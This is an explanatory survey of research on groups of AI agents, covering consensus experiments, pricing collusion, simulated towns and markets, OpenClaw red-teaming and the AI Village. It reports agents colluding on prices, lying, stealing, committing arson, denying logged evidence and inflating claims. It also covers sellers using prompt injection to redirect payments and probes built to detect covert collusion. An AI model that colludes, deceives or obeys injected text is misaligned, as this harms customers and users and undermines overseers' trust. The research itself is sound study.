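The product x_i x_j is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent leaves the meeting in state k. The sum therefore counts arrivals in state k, and the −x_k term counts departures. The equation correctly predicts which word large groups settle on. It also explains why, as an exception to the general pattern, large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more". For "less" and "more", full agreement on either word is unstable, so the group drifts away from it. The equation tracks 1,365 shares however many agents there are, which brings it close to the kind of shortcut that Bedau's definition of weak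 emergence excludes.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Agents in the naming game see one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia let each agent see all the others' choices. They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half of the agents start with one option and half with the other. The program picks an agent at random, gives it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory and earn no points, neither option is correct, and the prompt doesn't include an instruction to agree.

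The options were the letters k and z instead of "yes" and "no", because models strongly preferred "yes". The program also swapped the two letters at random throughout, to cancel any remaining preference for one of them. In groups of 50, with about ten choices per agent, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the group by the majority's lead, m, which is the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. If 75 of 100 agents support the first option, m is 0.5. The probability that an agent chooses the first option closely followed

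P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures the pull of the majority. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and at a very high β it always joins the larger side. The curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

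The formula also predicts where a group ends up. Count support for the first option as +1 and support for the second as −1, so that the group's average is m. An agent that chooses again gives an answer that averages

P(m) × 1 + [1 − P(m)] × (−1) = 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm)

Each new choice therefore replaces an answer that averages m with one that averages tanh(βm). A positive lead grows if tanh(βm) is larger than m and shrinks if it is smaller. It stays where it is, apart from random variation, when

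m = tanh(βm)

Suppose β is 0.8 and the lead is 0.5. New answers then average tanh(0.4), or about 0.38, so the lead shrinks. Every other lead also shrinks, so m = 0 is the only solution. If β is 1.5, new answers average tanh(0.75), or about 0.64, and the lead grows. It stops growing at about 0.86, where 93 of 100 agents support one option and seven support the other. An even split also solves the equation, but even the smallest lead in either direction will grow. The change comes at β = 1 because tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm for small leads.

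A lead of 0.86 falls short of full agreement. When nearly everyone supports one option, each agent has a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other, so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β is larger than half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and about 3.5 for a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by a longer calculation. Below it, the group reaches full agreement only by a rare coincidence, and the waiting time grows exponentially with group size.

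For most models, the pull of the majority also weakened as the group grew. Each of these models therefore had a critical group size above which full agreement became very unlikely. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, because in the preprint the time that 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run, and the result for Claude is inferred from its measured β.

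The researchers compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 stable relationships. The comparison seems weak, since agents that read a list of letters have no relationships to maintain. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment does not show that the agents understood one another or meant to cooperate. A language model given a long list of mostly k's may simply continue the pattern. The group would converge either way, but the explanation matters for predicting what agents would do when the majority's view is presented in another form.

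These results seem to conflict with those of Flint and colleagues, whose large groups became more predictable rather than losing their ability to agree. Agents see different information in the two designs, so Flint and colleagues treat them as separate cases. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Garcia and others measured the majority force of three newer models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. It stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew. The weakening in large groups may therefore be specific to older models.

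The same follow-up study replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as environmental policy. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that groups of 50 agents often got stuck for long periods in positions that went against their members' leanings or safety training. A few stubborn agents could push a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents.

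### Agents that set prices

Pricing experiments are closer to a real use of AI and to a real harm, because sellers that avoid competing can overcharge their customers. Economists first studied pricing programs that learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), those programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, which limits their practical use. A language model doesn't need this training because a seller can instruct it in ordinary words.

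Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. In the latest version of the study, from August 2026, the agents quickly reach prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Similar results appear in auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided up the market, as rival firms might by each concentrating on a different product.

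Fish and colleagues analysed what drives the agents' behaviour and found that concern about price wars contributes to the high prices. This is better evidence of a group effect than high prices alone, since a seller worries about a price war only if it expects its rivals to react. Without this finding, the agents might just be bad at pricing and charge too much for that reason.

Their most useful finding for the study of closed systems is that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. Two sellers could therefore use the same model and get quite different prices. An outsider who tests that model with their own prompt learns what it can do, but not what a particular seller's agent is doing under instructions only that seller can read.

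### From a built group to a deployed one

If a provider adds hidden instructions to every request, they can also affect the experiments themselves by influencing all the agents at once. This matters little when researchers compare two groups that both receive the instructions, such as one with a committed minority and one without. It matters more for an absolute figure like GPT-4o's critical size of 80, which might differ in a product with other instructions. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of their prompt and found that the results barely changed for the most advanced models and varied somewhat for weaker ones. This offers only limited reassurance because all five wordings made nearly the same request.

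An unannounced update would be worse, because groups tested in the second week might run on a different model from those tested in the first. The naming-game and 1,000-agent studies both list dated model versions, such as the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This helps as long as the provider doesn't change those versions. Researchers can also run the same prompts at the start and end of an experiment and compare the answers.

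Once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Experiments on Llama, Phi and Qwen can still be repeated, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep running those models. Other researchers could also use Flint and colleagues' table of GPT-4o's choices to build new groups after the model is gone, but only for the same prompt and word pairs. Publication also lags behind the release of new models. Every model in the two 2026 journal studies was more than a year old when the studies appeared, and the later measurements on GPT-5 mini show how quickly a finding about group size can go out of date.

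Cost limits the largest experiments most. Every choice by every agent is a paid request, and in the 1,000-agent study each request also lists all the other agents, so the text needed for one round grows with the square of the group's size. De Marzo and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of their comparison of group sizes because it was too expensive. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and Fish and colleagues had support from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some of the research on closed models therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies that make them. This does not make the findings suspect, and several are unflattering to the companies.

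The most serious objection is that the tasks lack almost everything that deployed agents deal with. A coding agent has a goal, tools and a long history, and its choices have consequences. The researchers left these out on purpose. Ashery and colleagues wanted a design simple enough that they could interpret the results. Flint and colleagues kept the structure of the interaction fixed to separate the effect of group size from other influences. They compare their approach to the minimal models that physicists and social scientists use, and they accept that the same models might have different biases in a more natural setting. As a partial check, they let agents add short written reasons for their choices, and larger groups still became more biased and more predictable. They have not yet established whether reversals still occur in this richer version.

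This is a good defence of the claim that interaction can produce biases which tests of isolated agents miss, because one clear case is enough to establish that claim and a simple case is easier to check. It gives much less support to any particular number. A critical size of 80 agents or a tipping point of 21% comes from one prompt and one model, and there is no reason to expect the same number in a company's coding agents.

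De Marzo went further and told Dolan that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents want the same thing, but the naming game gives some reason for doubt. The game rewards both players equally for a match, yet Ashery and colleagues found that agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss of points to lower the partner's score.

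## Simulated towns, ecologies and markets

Simulated worlds give agents some of what the naming game and the pricing experiments leave out, such as tools, longer memories and neighbours whose actions affect them. The researchers still control nearly everything around the model.

A simulated world is a program with a few standard parts. The environment is a map or a market that keeps track of who is where and who owns what. Each agent has a memory and some tools, meaning actions that the program will carry out on request. Some resource, usually energy or money, is scarce, so using it for one thing leaves less for another. A clock determines when agents act, and a log records what they do. On each turn, the program describes the agent's surroundings in text and the model replies with an action. The program then checks that the action is possible and updates the environment and the log.

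Park, O'Brien and colleagues made this design well known with *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 agents lived in a small town called Smallville. The program saved each agent's experiences, scored their importance and had the model draw general conclusions from them. The aim was believable social behaviour. Nothing was scarce, and no agent could die. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues compare Smallville with their own platform and note that Smallville ran for at most seven simulated days, used a single model and offered few actions.

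### Five towns with different models

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of one town, each with ten agents, for about 15 days. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same agent roles, written rules, starting resources and set of more than 120 tools. Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, also ran the study and published further figures on a web page, *Emergence World*.

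Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. Proposals that win 70% support at the town hall can change the rules, add a tool or permanently remove an agent.

| World | Deaths, out of 10 agents | Recorded crimes | Votes on proposals |
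|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 683, still rising at the end | A moderate number, 55% to 85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10, within about four days | 183 | A few, mostly in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 10, within seven days | 2 | None |
| All four models | 7 | 352 | The most of any world, with approval near 55% |

The researchers used the agents' tool calls to count crimes, which they defined as successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The totals in the table come from Emergence AI. The paper's agent-by-agent breakdown of the mixed world adds up to only 237, even though it includes at least one threat, which the definition excludes. The researchers also had an AI model look for rule-breaking in all 70,489 logged actions. It flagged 600 actions in the mixed world because it also counted lies, failed attempts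 and mentions of earlier crimes. By either method, Gemini's world has the most offences of the three violent worlds and Grok's has the fewest, but the individual totals are unreliable.

Emergence AI suggests that the 98% approval in Claude's world came from agents rubber-stamping proposals, but many votes may have closed before any dissenters took part. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it, and proposals received an average of 5.7 votes.

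Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving the number, and reported one representative run for each. They write that the general outcome was consistent across runs, but the figures varied. The models were also not matched in ability. All four were relatively cheap versions, and the Grok agents used a variant without a reasoning step.

Worlds that each contain only one model can differ because the models differ. The mixed world offers better evidence of emergent behaviour because the same models had different neighbours there. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude agents committed no offences among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.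 Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

In the log, all three of Claude's offences came from one agent, Kade, after a Gemini agent had twice burned down both Kade's home and the public library. Kade threatened the arsonist and then stole from it twice. Kade was retaliating against one offender, which doesn't show that it had adopted a general norm of stealing. The retaliation still matters for safety, because a test with only Claude agents would not have provoked it.

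The change in Grok's behaviour is larger but harder to explain. The mixed world had Grok agents in only three of the ten roles, and the all-Grok world lasted about four days, so the neighbours, the mix of roles and the length of the run all changed at once. A cleaner test would keep an agent's role fixed, change only its neighbours and repeat the run many times.

Crimes in the mixed world eventually levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect internal restraint. Emergence AI reports that this happened when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths are a simpler explanation.

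### A market where the best purchase is known

Most people who use agents are more likely to have them shop than to put them in a simulated town. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. The work comes mainly from Microsoft, and the software is open.

A buyer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, sends questions to businesses, receives offers and pays for one. A seller's agent answers questions and makes offers. It has information about its own menu, prices and facilities, but not about the customer's budget or preferences. The researchers invented every customer and business, so they knew the cheapest purchase that would satisfy each request and could compare the agents' choices with it.

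They scored a purchase as

utility = V × F − P

where V is the value to the customer of having the request met, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the requested items. If the items cost $12 on average, V is $24, and a suitable purchase at $12 scores 12. The same purchase from a restaurant without the requested live music scores −12. Adding up the scores of all completed purchases gives consumer welfare.

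Bansal and colleagues varied search quality, the number of results returned and the sellers' use of manipulation. They ran each experiment five times. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the search returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries.

Welfare also fell when the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from.

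The most striking bias was towards the first offer. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web summary of the study, reports that GPT-4o accepted the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%, and OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b 80%. Every published share is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 choices, but the pattern is strong and appears in models from several companies. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for a fast reply over a better offer.

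Some sellers also tried to manipulate buyers with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent (prompt injection). Prompt injection redirected every payment to the manipulative seller when the buyer's agent used GPT-4o or either of two small open-weight models, but it had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

A test of a single buyer could reveal a habit of accepting the first offer. The effect on the group would come later, if sellers began to compete on speed instead of quality. Microsoft warns of this, but the study does not show it because the simulated sellers did not adapt over time. The harm from long lists may depend more on interaction between agents. Bansal and colleagues hypothesise that a longer list leads a buyer to contact more unsuitable sellers, whose early offers it then accepts. They add that their design choices may have contributed.

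### An ecology with written notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, is a simulation for studying what a population of agents passes on. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with 50 units of energy. They lose one unit per step, regain energy by eating, and die when they run out of energy or reach 100 steps. They can give energy to neighbours, take it from them, or use 50 units to create offspring.

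Agents can also write notes, which the researchers call artifacts. A note can outlast its author, and any agent that reaches the cell containing it can read and change it. A run can last up to 3,000 steps, and knowledge survives that long only if agents pass it on through notes or messages.

The researchers compared eight versions of this world, with five runs of each. All of them used the same open-weight model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. A run ended early if every agent died. Six of the versions gave these averages:

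| Version | Length of run, in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Prompt contains only the rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents see 20 steps and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The version with unreadable notes cuts a channel between the agents. Its groups showed the least division of labour and shared memory of any version, and its individual agents were the most aggressive. This is good evidence that the notes helped agents coordinate. Yet these populations also lasted longest. The researchers think this was probably because the agents had less to process. If so, the shorter prompts may also explain some of the other differences. A version with dummy notes could test this.

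### The AI Anthropologist

A single run of TerraLingua can produce thousands of notes, too many for people to read closely, so the researchers used Claude models to analyse the logs after each run. They call this system the AI Anthropologist. It does not affect the agents, which cannot see its judgments.

For each agent, the analysis has two stages:

1. **Annotation.** The model reads the agent's log and labels events, longer-lasting behaviours and larger patterns, using a fixed list of labels such as "deception", "altruism" and "specialization". It must give the time, a confidence score and an exact quotation for each event or behaviour. An extra label, "unexpected", covers patterns that the list leaves out.
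2. **Audit.** In a second pass, the model compares each label with the log and accepts, rejects or corrects it.

To study groups, the researchers use an ordinary algorithm to sort agents into communities by how often and how closely they interacted. The model then labels each community's combined log in the same way. It also scores every new note for novelty from 0 to 5 and proposes which earlier notes inspired it. The researchers average five novelty scores for each note. Their main measure of the length of chains of related notes includes only links with a confidence of at least 0.7.

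With this process, researchers can find things that a count of actions would miss. One agent wrote a note warning that food was sparse in the south. In its recorded reasoning, the agent said it meant the warning to mislead others and leave it "a clear path". An outsider who saw only the note could not tell whether it was a lie or a mistake.

These checks can miss errors. Exact quotations let a human reader verify a label, but they don't show what the model overlooked. An audit by the same system can repeat the first pass's misunderstandings, and averaging five scores reduces random variation but doesn't remove a bias the scores share. The researchers say they compared the system's analyses with human assessments, but they give no results.

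The world with unreadable notes provides an accidental check on the AI Anthropologist, which still found chains of up to 51 related notes there on average, compared with 175 in the standard version. Some of those links may be real, because agents could remember their own notes and mention them in messages. Others may exist only because copies of one model write similar notes, which is the problem of common causes again. The researchers' reading of the "cultural norms" label is also hard to test. The label was most frequent in the world without readable notes, which they took as a sign that norms there did not last. They could have concluded that norms depend on notes if it had been least frequent there.

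Emergence World used a stricter check. An AI model searched the logs and flagged 81 actions as deception, and Akkil and colleagues compared these flags with the record of credits and other stored data. They confirmed 39, rejected 14 and could not verify 17. The other 11 belonged to experiments that the agents had openly declared. Several of the rejected flags were true accusations of theft or arson that the model had labelled as invented. The confirmed lies were mostly false claims of having no credits, and Claude's crime-free world had the most, with 18. One lie sent to five agents counted five times, so there were far fewer separate episodes. AI analysts also made errors in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where the record is messier than a simulation's database.

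### From simulated worlds to deployed agents

Prompt wording is an obvious threat to the external validity of these simulations, which is how far their results hold outside the original setting. In TerraLingua, a short prompt passage encouraging creativity cut the average run from 1,671 steps to 108 because agents wrote notes and neglected to eat, even though the model, food supply and available actions were unchanged. Seemingly harmless phrases also changed the outcome of the pricing experiments.

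Tools matter in a similar way. In Emergence World, the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", but warns that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool calls arson a criminal act, but tells the agent to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording comes close to telling the agent to act out a role. Claude's agents received the same text and burned nothing, so the models responded differently to it. But the 683 crimes in Gemini's world may partly reflect how readily a model plays a character, and a coding agent at work has no character to play and no arson tool.

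A related doubt is that agents may be repeating human stories from their training data. Late in one TerraLingua run, some notes contained orders for all agents to report to a command hub, others contained a "freedom manifesto" in response, and a new threat of punishment followed. This may show how institutions form under scarcity, or the model may be continuing a familiar plot about tyranny and revolt. Emergence AI describes an agent that cast the deciding vote for its own removal and justified this in its diary as a last act of agency. The vote is recorded in the log, but the explanation in the diary could easily be borrowed from literature. One partial remedy is to remove the familiar wording, as De Marzo and colleagues did when they replaced "yes" and "no" with meaningless letters. But deployed agents learned from the same stories, so they could still repeat these patterns outside a simulation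 if the circumstances resemble the plot.

Agents may also recognise that their world is artificial. Emergence AI reports that some agents recognised that other "worlds" existed, and that one tested whether its public posts could influence the human operators. The company treats this as awareness that nobody programmed, although each agent is told at the start of its prompt that it lives in "Emergence World, an agent civilization", and later that there are secrets to uncover there "and beyond". An agent that thinks it is in a game has less reason to avoid arson, while one that suspects a safety test may behave unusually well. Researchers can't simply adjust the results for these effects, because they could bias them in either direction.

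Simulation allows controlled comparisons that would be impossible or dangerous elsewhere. Outside researchers cannot erase the shared notes of a company's agents for a week, and they should not plant fraudulent instructions in a real market to see who pays. A simulation can also be repeated from the same starting point, with a complete record of each run. These are strong advantages, but only if researchers use them. TerraLingua and Magentic Marketplace have five runs per condition, while Emergence World has only one published run per world, which makes each world a single sample. Akkil and colleagues accept this limit and describe their findings as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. They also released their prompts and logs, so others can check the counts and run the towns again.

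Emergence AI's broader claims do not meet that standard. It argues that agent societies reach tipping points at which they either coordinate fully or collapse, possibly too quickly for human overseers to intervene. Five towns are too few to establish this, and the mixed town, with three survivors and an active economy, doesn't fit the pattern well. The crime totals and model ranking should not be assumed to apply to deployed agents either.

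It is much safer to conclude that both the model and the prompt can greatly affect how a simulated population fares, because clear examples are enough to show this. Emergence World gave towns the same rules, roles and tools but different models, and the towns had very different fates. TerraLingua kept the model the same and changed one passage of the prompt, which also led to very different outcomes. An outsider who knows only the model or only the instructions behind a company's agents therefore has a poor basis for predicting how they will behave as a group.

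TerraLingua's repeated comparisons also support causal claims about its own world, such as the effect of the creative prompt. Whether these claims hold for other models is still unknown. Cognizant AI Lab announced in *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) that anyone can now add an agent to the simulation, which should make this question easier to study. Open platforms with real tools can also remove some of the artificiality.

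The preference for first offers has the best chance of carrying over to deployed agents, because a shopping agent does much the same job in a simulated market as in a real one. Outsiders could test for this preference in a closed product, without seeing its prompt or logs, by setting up two test shops with different offers, varying which one replies first, and recording where the agent buys.

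## Open agent platforms as stand-ins for closed systems

When outsiders cannot test a company's agents, they can study an open system with similar parts. Unlike agents in a simulated town, agents in such a system have real tools, so they can delete actual files and send emails that people receive. Because the researchers run the system themselves, they can also keep the records that a company would hold back, including every prompt, message, tool call and change to an agent's memory.

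Some stand-ins are more open than others. Often only the scaffold is open, and the model it calls is closed. Researchers can then read and change everything around the model, but the provider can still update the model or filter its answers. If the model is open-weight too, researchers can keep a fixed copy, retrain it and inspect its internal workings, provided they run it on hardware they control. If someone else hosts it, there can still be a closed layer around the model. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent named Quinn that used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 through a service run by the model's developer, Moonshot AI. Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which the paper attributes to the provider's interface.

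### OpenClaw and its six agents

OpenClaw is free software, first published in November 2025, that turns a language model of the user's choice into an agent that runs around the clock. The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files that hold its instructions, personality, long-term notes and daily logs, and the agent can edit all of them. A scheduler prompts the agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and runs other tasks at set times. People and other agents can reach it through chat services such as Discord. It can run commands, install software and browse the web.

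OpenClaw has many of the same parts as commercial agents, but with OpenClaw researchers can choose the model, put each agent on its own isolated machine and follow every edit to its memory. *Agents of Chaos* says the study would have been impossible without open-source projects like OpenClaw.

The team ran six agents in February 2026. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira used a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, and shared a second server. The agents had email accounts and unrestricted permission to run commands on their own machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. The report describes eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five other attempts that did not work as the researchers planned. The researchers aimed to show that certain failures can happen, so the study gives no estimate of how often they do.

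Many of the failures involved one person and one agent, as when an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Others depended on contact between agents. One researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow rules in an outside document that the researcher could keep editing. Ash then shared the document with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too. In another case, the agent Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second Flux, and began posting its source code to compare the two.

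A researcher also told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol, and then switched off the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* mistakenly reported that this loop lasted nine days or more, which would have been a much more serious failure. An earlier mistake had inspired the test. The agents' owner had panicked over a seemingly endless conversation and shut Flux down, but later learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The team has published the raw logs, so readers can check such claims, whereas on a closed platform either mistake could easily have gone uncorrected.

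Some contact between agents was protective. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying. This is good evidence of influence, because the two agents had the same model and scaffold but behaved differently until they talked. But the researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

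Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that someone had hijacked the owner's accounts. Their agreement, which one of them called "good redundancy", was weak redundancy at best, since two copies of a model are likely to judge an email alike. Both had also confirmed their owner's identity through the supposedly hijacked Discord account.

The setting made failures more likely than in a careful deployment. The team deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. People also initiated most of the agents' actions. The study is therefore better evidence about agents that strangers can talk to than about agents acting on their own.

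### The AI Village

Most of the models in the AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, are closed, but anyone can watch the agents work and read their chat, memories and reasoning summaries. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and they share a group chat and usually a goal. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models from five companies worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. By 2026 the Village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

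*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts the project's cost at about $50,000 a year and lists the human role as set-up only. That description fits the later months better than the first ones, when people could join the chat and helped the agents raise $2,000 for charity. The organisers closed the chat to the public partway through a merchandise-selling contest, but they still sometimes stepped in when agents got stuck.

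In one early episode, OpenAI's o3 told the other agents about a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. The others agreed without checking, and the group lost more than eight hours. An agent working alone could also have invented the list, but here the false belief spread to every agent through the chat.

The best-supported group effect comes from a contest to play the most computer games. Agents announced which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and Tekofsky reports that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. The organisers reran the contest without the shared information, and each agent stuck with the first game it had found. This comparison supports a causal claim much better than the original logs do, although Tekofsky doesn't say how many reruns there were.

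Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes how the group could also lose confidence in a true record. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the public chat that it was one. When another agent pointed this out, Sonnet denied it, even after a third agent produced the timestamped logs. Some agents could not find the message, and the agent that first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

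In another case, agents increasingly exaggerated a claim as they stored and repeated it. They had built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which may have been automatic. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The scaffold may have contributed, because agents regularly condense their experience into a memory file and can lose the doubts about a conclusion while keeping the conclusion itself.

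Public logs let several observers study the same events, but they are far too long to read in full. AI Digest offers a daily timeline with summaries written by a Claude model, and warns that the summaries may contain errors. The organisers also reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, about 0.06%, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. Agents made many other false claims without stating such an intention, so this percentage does not measure how often they lied.

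The Village has only one lasting copy of each model, so observers cannot easily tell whether a behaviour is typical of the model or a result of that copy's history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded repeated interface errors in its memory and came to treat its own misclicks as further bugs. A fresh copy might have behaved differently. Tekofsky therefore treats the events as proof that certain behaviours can occur, and advises caution about generalising from them.

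### Reading a group from the inside

Even complete logs contain only what the agents wrote and did. *Social Priors* (2026), a study in which agents built on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B share a fishery, cautions that an agent's private decision text does not directly measure its hidden intentions. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to tell one kind of case from another by patterns in those numbers.

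In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents running on four open-weight models. They trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude secretly. To judge a new group, they scored each agent and combined the scores. This is harder than judging a single agent because the monitor doesn't know which agents are colluding, and ten agents can form 1,013 different coalitions of two or more. No single way of combining the scores worked best on every task.

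In one test, agents playing blackjack colluded through hidden signals in their public behaviour. Claude models that read the transcripts could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had first seen examples of such signals. The best method based on probes had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of the four models. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen colluding case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

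Rose and colleagues also tried the probes in settings where agents colluded without being instructed to. In one of these, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so searching for an explicit agreement would have missed nearly all of them. But the probes worked only partially in these settings, which are closer to emergent behaviour than the instructed cases.

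*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found a likely reason. In the original tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. The researchers added agents that received the instruction and refused to follow it. The original type of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A new probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model processed.

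They then gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices separated agents that chose to collude from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73, again with the instruction removed. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the decision itself. However, the probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

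Internal states can also help explain why agents agree. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents that give in to a unanimous majority still represent the premise of their original answer. Their messages look the same as those of agents that the majority has persuaded. The difference could help predict what an agent does after it leaves the group. Outsiders cannot measure a closed model's internal states, and they cannot simply transfer a probe trained on an open model, because each model has its own activations.

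### What has to match

A finding from a stand-in carries over only if the closed system is similar in the respects that produced it. Five are especially important:

- Model ability. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures how often models abandon a correct answer when a unanimous majority gives a wrong one. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, the rate exceeded 20% in only two of 36 combinations of model and task. A stand-in that uses a small model may therefore exaggerate herding.
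- Training. Models that perform equally well alone can have different habits in a group.
- Scaffold. Tools determine which channels agents can use, and memory determines what they carry from one day to the next.
- Number of agents. In the word-choice experiments, some preferences reversed only above a certain group size. No Discord server in *Agents of Chaos* had more than four of the study's agents.
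- Incentives. Agents have more reason to communicate if they share a problem that is hard to solve alone.

A close match on one of these can hide a mismatch on another, as an experiment by Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, makes clear. They gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test only eight inputs per function and then had to predict the outputs for new inputs. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but no other agents, and did not ask anyone to communicate. The score for each function was

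s = 1 / (1 + MSE)

where MSE is the average squared error of the predictions. Perfect predictions score 1. The researchers scaled the functions so that always answering zero scores about 0.5.

Google's Argon 4 agents posted about 29 messages per run when given a message board, and their average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it. For a single function, that would mean squared error falling from about 0.59 to 0.06. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does almost as well as Argon when working alone, but its agents posted only about five messages per run, and the board hardly improved their scores. If Argon were closed to outsiders, and they chose DeepSeek as a stand-in because the two perform similarly alone, they would conclude that giving agents a message board makes little difference.

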